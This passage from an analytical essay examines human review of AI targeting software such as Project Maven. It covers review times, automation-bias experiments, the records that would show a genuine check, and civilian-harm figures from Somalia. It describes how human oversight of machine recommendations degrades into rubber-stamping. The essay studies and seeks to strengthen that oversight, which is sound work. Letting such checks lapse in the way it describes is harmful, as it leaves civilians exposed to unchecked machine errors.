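If one commander had to approve every target that day, and also needed to sleep and eat, the average would be shorter than 86 seconds, as the second row shows. The 86 seconds are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the time anyone had to decide.

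The result also depends on which day we choose. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* cites Central Command's count of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, or about 317 a day over 41 days. Dividing 24 hours by 317 gives about four and a half minutes per target. Reviewers didn't necessarily have three times as long on an average day as on the first. They may have had less time, since staff probably found more of the later targets during the fighting.

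Much of the author's concern still holds without the 86-second figure. The article's main claim is that militaries built their review procedures for a slower pace and can't keep them unchanged while using software that proposes targets this fast. A force can keep up by adding reviewers or starting earlier, as in the last two rows of the table, but someone then has to supply those reviewers or wait those two weeks.

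Adding reviewers also doesn't help with every kind of decision. The article cites British practice, in which a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. It then describes a hypothetical commander who is responsible for many coalition deaths, is staying near an important cultural site, and is in secret contact with a group exploring a ceasefire. A strike would be lawful but would probably end the talks, and the commander is about to leave for an unknown destination.

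One of 50 reviewers working through a queue would probably not know that negotiations had begun. Each reviewer sees a small part of the list, while the political effect of a strike depends on what else is happening. Preparing earlier also helps less here. A building usually stays where it is, but a strike that was wise in January may be a mistake in February because talks have started. Such decisions have to go to a few senior people late in the process, and hiring more analysts doesn't give them more time. For them, a calculation that assumes a single reviewer may be roughly right, though they would need to see only the difficult cases, not all 1,000.

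The article argues that armed forces should keep using the software, but that allied governments should decide now which judgements people must keep. They should also use AI to improve the review. A program could point out that a strike would upset an ally, or search for reasons to reject each proposed target. Investigators would need records that let them reconstruct a mistake, as they did after a US strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed civilians.

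The author concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. By the formula, spending five minutes questioning each of 1,000 proposals would take about 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 11 people. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably assign 11 people to this work, but they would also need access to information that the software didn't use.

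## Judging whether a short review still checks anything

The time a review needs depends on what the reviewer has to find out. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the account of a survivor, Barakat, who said he was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

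The software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person could have confirmed this in a second. Finding out who was inside mattered far more and would have taken longer.

The time a reviewer needs also depends on whether the target is a tank or a house. An analyst who has followed a tank on video for ten minutes needs only a glance to confirm that it is still a tank, because the turret and tracks are visible. Nobody can see from the air who lives in a house, so someone has to work it out from phone records or from days of watching people come and go, and then check that it is still true that night.

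A rough test of any reported review time is whether the reviewer could have read the evidence that might have changed the answer. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so an officer can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. That is enough time for the male-or-female check reported from Gaza, but not for reading a file that explains why the army thinks a man is a militant. Passing this test doesn't show that the officer read the evidence, since an officer with five minutes may spend them looking at a label.

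### Signs of a real check, and the records that would show them

The first question is whether the reviewer **can see the underlying evidence**, such as the video and the intercepted call, or only a label and a score. RUSI's article on Gaza argues that analysts and commanders need to understand how and why a model arrived at both the target and its degree of certainty. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, similarly says in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that commanders should have access to the intelligence so that they can question the target themselves. The record to ask for is the access log, which would show what the reviewer opened before approving the target, and for how long. The log can't show whether the reviewer was paying attention, but it would reveal if an officer had approved 50 targets without opening any files.

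A reviewer who sees only the data the software used may repeat its mistake, so it also matters whether the reviewer **has information the machine lacked**, such as a newer satellite picture or a call to a nearby unit. RUSI's article recommends corroborating a machine's identification with a different kind of intelligence, such as phone signals or a human source. The target file can show what the reviewer had, provided it gives the date and origin of each item and who added it. The reviewer could check the software's identification only against items the software had not used. In the case of the school in Minab, there may have been very few of these.

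How the staff is organised also affects whether a short review still checks anything. In Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson says that Drew Cukor fought to bypass the intelligence branch and deliver AI directly to the people running operations. Like dropping the review of satellite images in Kyiv, bypassing that branch is faster but can remove people who might have spotted a mistake.

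Another sign is that the reviewer **rejects some targets**. Rejections can be counted in the log of decisions, which ideally also includes the reasons. But the right number of rejections depends on how often the software is wrong. For example, a program might scan 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers. It finds 60 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles, which makes 99 false alarms. The reviewers receive 159 candidates and should reject more than half. If they accept 95 percent, they approve at least 91 vehicles that aren't launchers. If the program had searched only a known launcher base, accepting 95 percent might be fine.

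Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures. A targeting staff could do the same during exercises by mixing targets known to be false into its queue. The share that reviewers catch would be a better measure of the check than how long it takes.

Rejecting the machine's advice can also be a mistake. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. The records therefore need to show both how many rejections there were and whether they were right.

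Finally, the reviewer must be able to **delay without penalty**. The useful records show how many cases reviewers held or sent back, how their superiors responded, and whether any quotas or performance reviews rewarded output. The default also matters, because a reviewer with doubts can hold up a strike that needs approval by doing nothing, but has to object in time to stop one that otherwise goes ahead.

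It is unclear how many of these records exist in a usable form. In early 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Yet a US military spokesperson has said there is "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes involved AI. Dorsey argues that a state has a responsibility to know. If the spokesperson is right, the military can't compare the strikes that used AI with those that didn't, and nobody can look up what a reviewer did with the software's advice in a particular case.

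### What people do when a machine disagrees

Without such records, the best evidence on how people treat a machine's advice comes from experiments. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked volunteers to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, a volunteer saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which symbol it had carried.

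A robot then agreed or disagreed. It had introduced itself as fallible, but the volunteers didn't know that its answers were random. They could keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they had been right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135, in person | 423, online |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
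| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, volunteers who had done clearly better than chance by themselves did worse than chance after the robot contradicted them. The robot's appearance made little difference, which matters because targeting software looks much more like a text box than a humanlike robot. Volunteers changed their answer in 65.1 percent of cases when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box, compared with 67.9 percent for a humanlike robot.

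The volunteers still used some judgment. They changed their minds less often when their first answer had been right, and were more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident at the start. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

Deferring to a second observer is reasonable, rather than blind obedience, if you think the observer saw better than you did. The volunteers did think so, rating the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9 in the second experiment. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better without any evidence of how well it performed.

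They could also take as long as they liked, but this didn't protect them because the symbol was gone and they had nothing left to examine. A longer review helps only if the reviewer still has evidence to check.

For the same reason, we can't use the experiments to measure how a deadline affects reviewers. A rushed reviewer probably relies on the machine more, but to measure this, researchers would have to show everyone the same evidence and the same faulty advice, and give some people 10 seconds and others several minutes.

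### Are soldiers different?

Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task wasn't meant to model how the military identifies targets. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz used a scenario closer to military work. Respondents identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They could trust the adviser too much, by giving up a correct answer because of bad advice, or too little, by ignoring good advice.

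*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reported the first run of the experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, while those with the least experience leaned slightly towards distrust. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

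This is a good reason not to apply the 58 or 67 percent from Holbrook's volunteers to an army. But cadets aren't targeting officers either. They were taking a compulsory international relations course, and 45 percent of those invited responded, for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. The survey took a median of 12 minutes. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training explains the result, but say they can't prove it.

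Real targeting staff have more training than the volunteers, colleagues to consult, and legal responsibility for what they do, all of which should make them more careful. But they also work long shifts under superiors who want results, and they may have used the same program for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If a program is right 99 times in a row, checking the hundredth case feels like a waste of time. A 12-minute survey can't reproduce that experience, so the cadets' result may overstate how careful experienced staff are.

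### "Accept, accept, accept"

The targeter Manson describes may be an example of this. He was an Army artilleryman who distrusted the software at first but later came to trust it. According to GZERO Media, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

His review looks weak by the signs above, because he could see little of the evidence behind each suggestion and the account mentions no rejections. But the account is one man's experience, retold by a journalist, and it doesn't include how many targets he accepted or how many were wrong. He may have been confirming obvious tanks that other people would still review before any strike. His trust in the software may have grown because he saw it get targets right or because he got used to it, and planting errors among its suggestions would have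 shown which.

His clicking is more worrying if the software was often wrong. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while analysts working with XVIII Airborne Corps managed 84 percent. If an analyst had always deferred to that version of Maven, their accuracy would have dropped from 84 percent to about 60. The software also did worse outside deserts, because its training data emphasised them.

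Maven's first-generation models were much weaker. Accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent, according to Manson's book as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

These figures should not be applied to the software US forces used in Iran in 2026, a later version with many more data sources. "Correctly identified" is also ambiguous. A program that misses 40 of 100 tanks and one that mislabels 40 of the 100 objects it flags could both score 60 percent. The reviewer never sees the missed tanks but is there to catch the mislabelled objects. Anyone judging a short review therefore needs to know how often flagged objects are mislabelled, for the current version and the terrain in question.

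Even perfect object recognition would not have helped the men in the car at Barisha. Maven's map outlines protected places such as schools and hospitals in blue, but it outlines a school only if someone has entered it as a school.

### Did harm rise with Maven in Somalia?

In November 2026 Airwars, working with The Intercept, published a comparison that tries to show what happens to civilians, which experiments and accuracy tests don't. Manson reports that Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. The US had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab in Somalia for over a decade, with drone strikes and raids. Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after that date. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the last row and last column are calculated from them by division.

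| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, since 153 strikes at the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

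The increase in the share of harmful strikes could also be chance. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the true risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap of that size would still occur roughly one time in four.

A lot changed in Somalia apart from the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Those rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. We would also expect more strikes if Maven worked as intended, since one of its aims was to find more targets.

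The counts are disputed. By February 2020, US Africa Command had accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. Amnesty International documented 14 deaths in five strikes between April 2017 and December 2018, Just Security reports. The official figure is probably far too low, but Airwars' count isn't necessarily exact either. If reporting from the area improved after 2017, better counting could explain part of the increase.

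The conclusion in The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) is fair, and more careful than its headline. The article reports no evidence that AI reduced harm, but acknowledges that AI's role is almost impossible to establish across enough cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The study counts against confident claims that the software made strikes safer for civilians. But it can't show that Maven made them more dangerous, and looser rules could have hidden a real benefit. It also doesn't cover how long anyone reviewed a target.

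A stronger study would compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same country and under the same rules. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes aided by Maven in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Manson adds that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. An army that tries out unproven software where mistakes harm it least has less reason to check the results carefully.

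### Using software to strengthen the review

Supporters of the software say it can improve reviews. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". There are two arguments for this view, and the evidence for them differs.

The first is that software takes over the searching and copying, which leaves people more time for judgement. Software does save labour, but there is still no evidence that staff spend the saved hours checking more closely.

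The second argument is that software could check each recommendation for mistakes. This is most convincing for factual errors. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analyses thousands of past incidents to find out how civilians were harmed. In one, a pilot wrongly linked information about a threat to the location of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked them. A program could compare the threat's reported position with the target's and warn the pilot if they differed. It could also detect that a picture is seven years old, or that a building has a website with a school's name on it. A computer can do these checks in seconds, and a tired analyst may skip them.

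Software could also help choose the weapon. RUSI's article describes a planning tool that would show the likely civilian harm from different bombs and aiming points faster than a person could calculate it. A human planner might then pick a smaller bomb or call off the strike. But the article concludes that the Israeli military used its systems in Gaza to find and strike more targets faster, rather than to choose them more carefully.

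Legal questions are harder. A program can check whether a site is on the no-strike list or whether an estimate of civilian deaths is missing, but deciding whether the expected deaths are excessive for what the strike would gain takes judgement. RUSI's 2024 article doubted that developers would program the law of war into such models. War on the Rocks is more hopeful, and proposes using AI within the process as a "live red team" that challenges every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It argues for this idea but does not test it.

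The most direct evidence for the proposal comes from the checking function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike. An unnamed person said it had caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many, how many it missed, or how many valid targets it flagged by mistake.

A checking program also creates a new risk of automation bias, which includes failing to act because a machine gave no alert. People at Central Command had apparently relied on Maven in this way before Minab. Suppose reviewers catch half of all wrong targets and a new program independently catches 60 percent. Together they would catch 80 percent. But if the reviewers relax because the program has already checked, and catch only 10 percent, the total falls to 64 percent, just 4 points better than the program alone. War on the Rocks adds that software that sorts the cases can also determine which options a commander sees.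 A sorting mistake might never reach the person who could have caught it.

An exercise could test all this at little cost. Two groups of trained staff would review the same target files, which would contain planted errors. One group would use the checking program and the other would not, and both would have a short deadline for some files. The organisers would count the errors caught, the good targets rejected and the minutes spent.

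In a real war, the corresponding test is to find out afterwards who was hit. RUSI's article argues that strike results should go back into the software, because a model that isn't corrected will repeat its errors. Reviewers who never learn of their mistakes will repeat them too. In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army stopped doing damage assessments after strikes on junior militants, so an officer who had approved a strike on the wrong man would probably never have found out.
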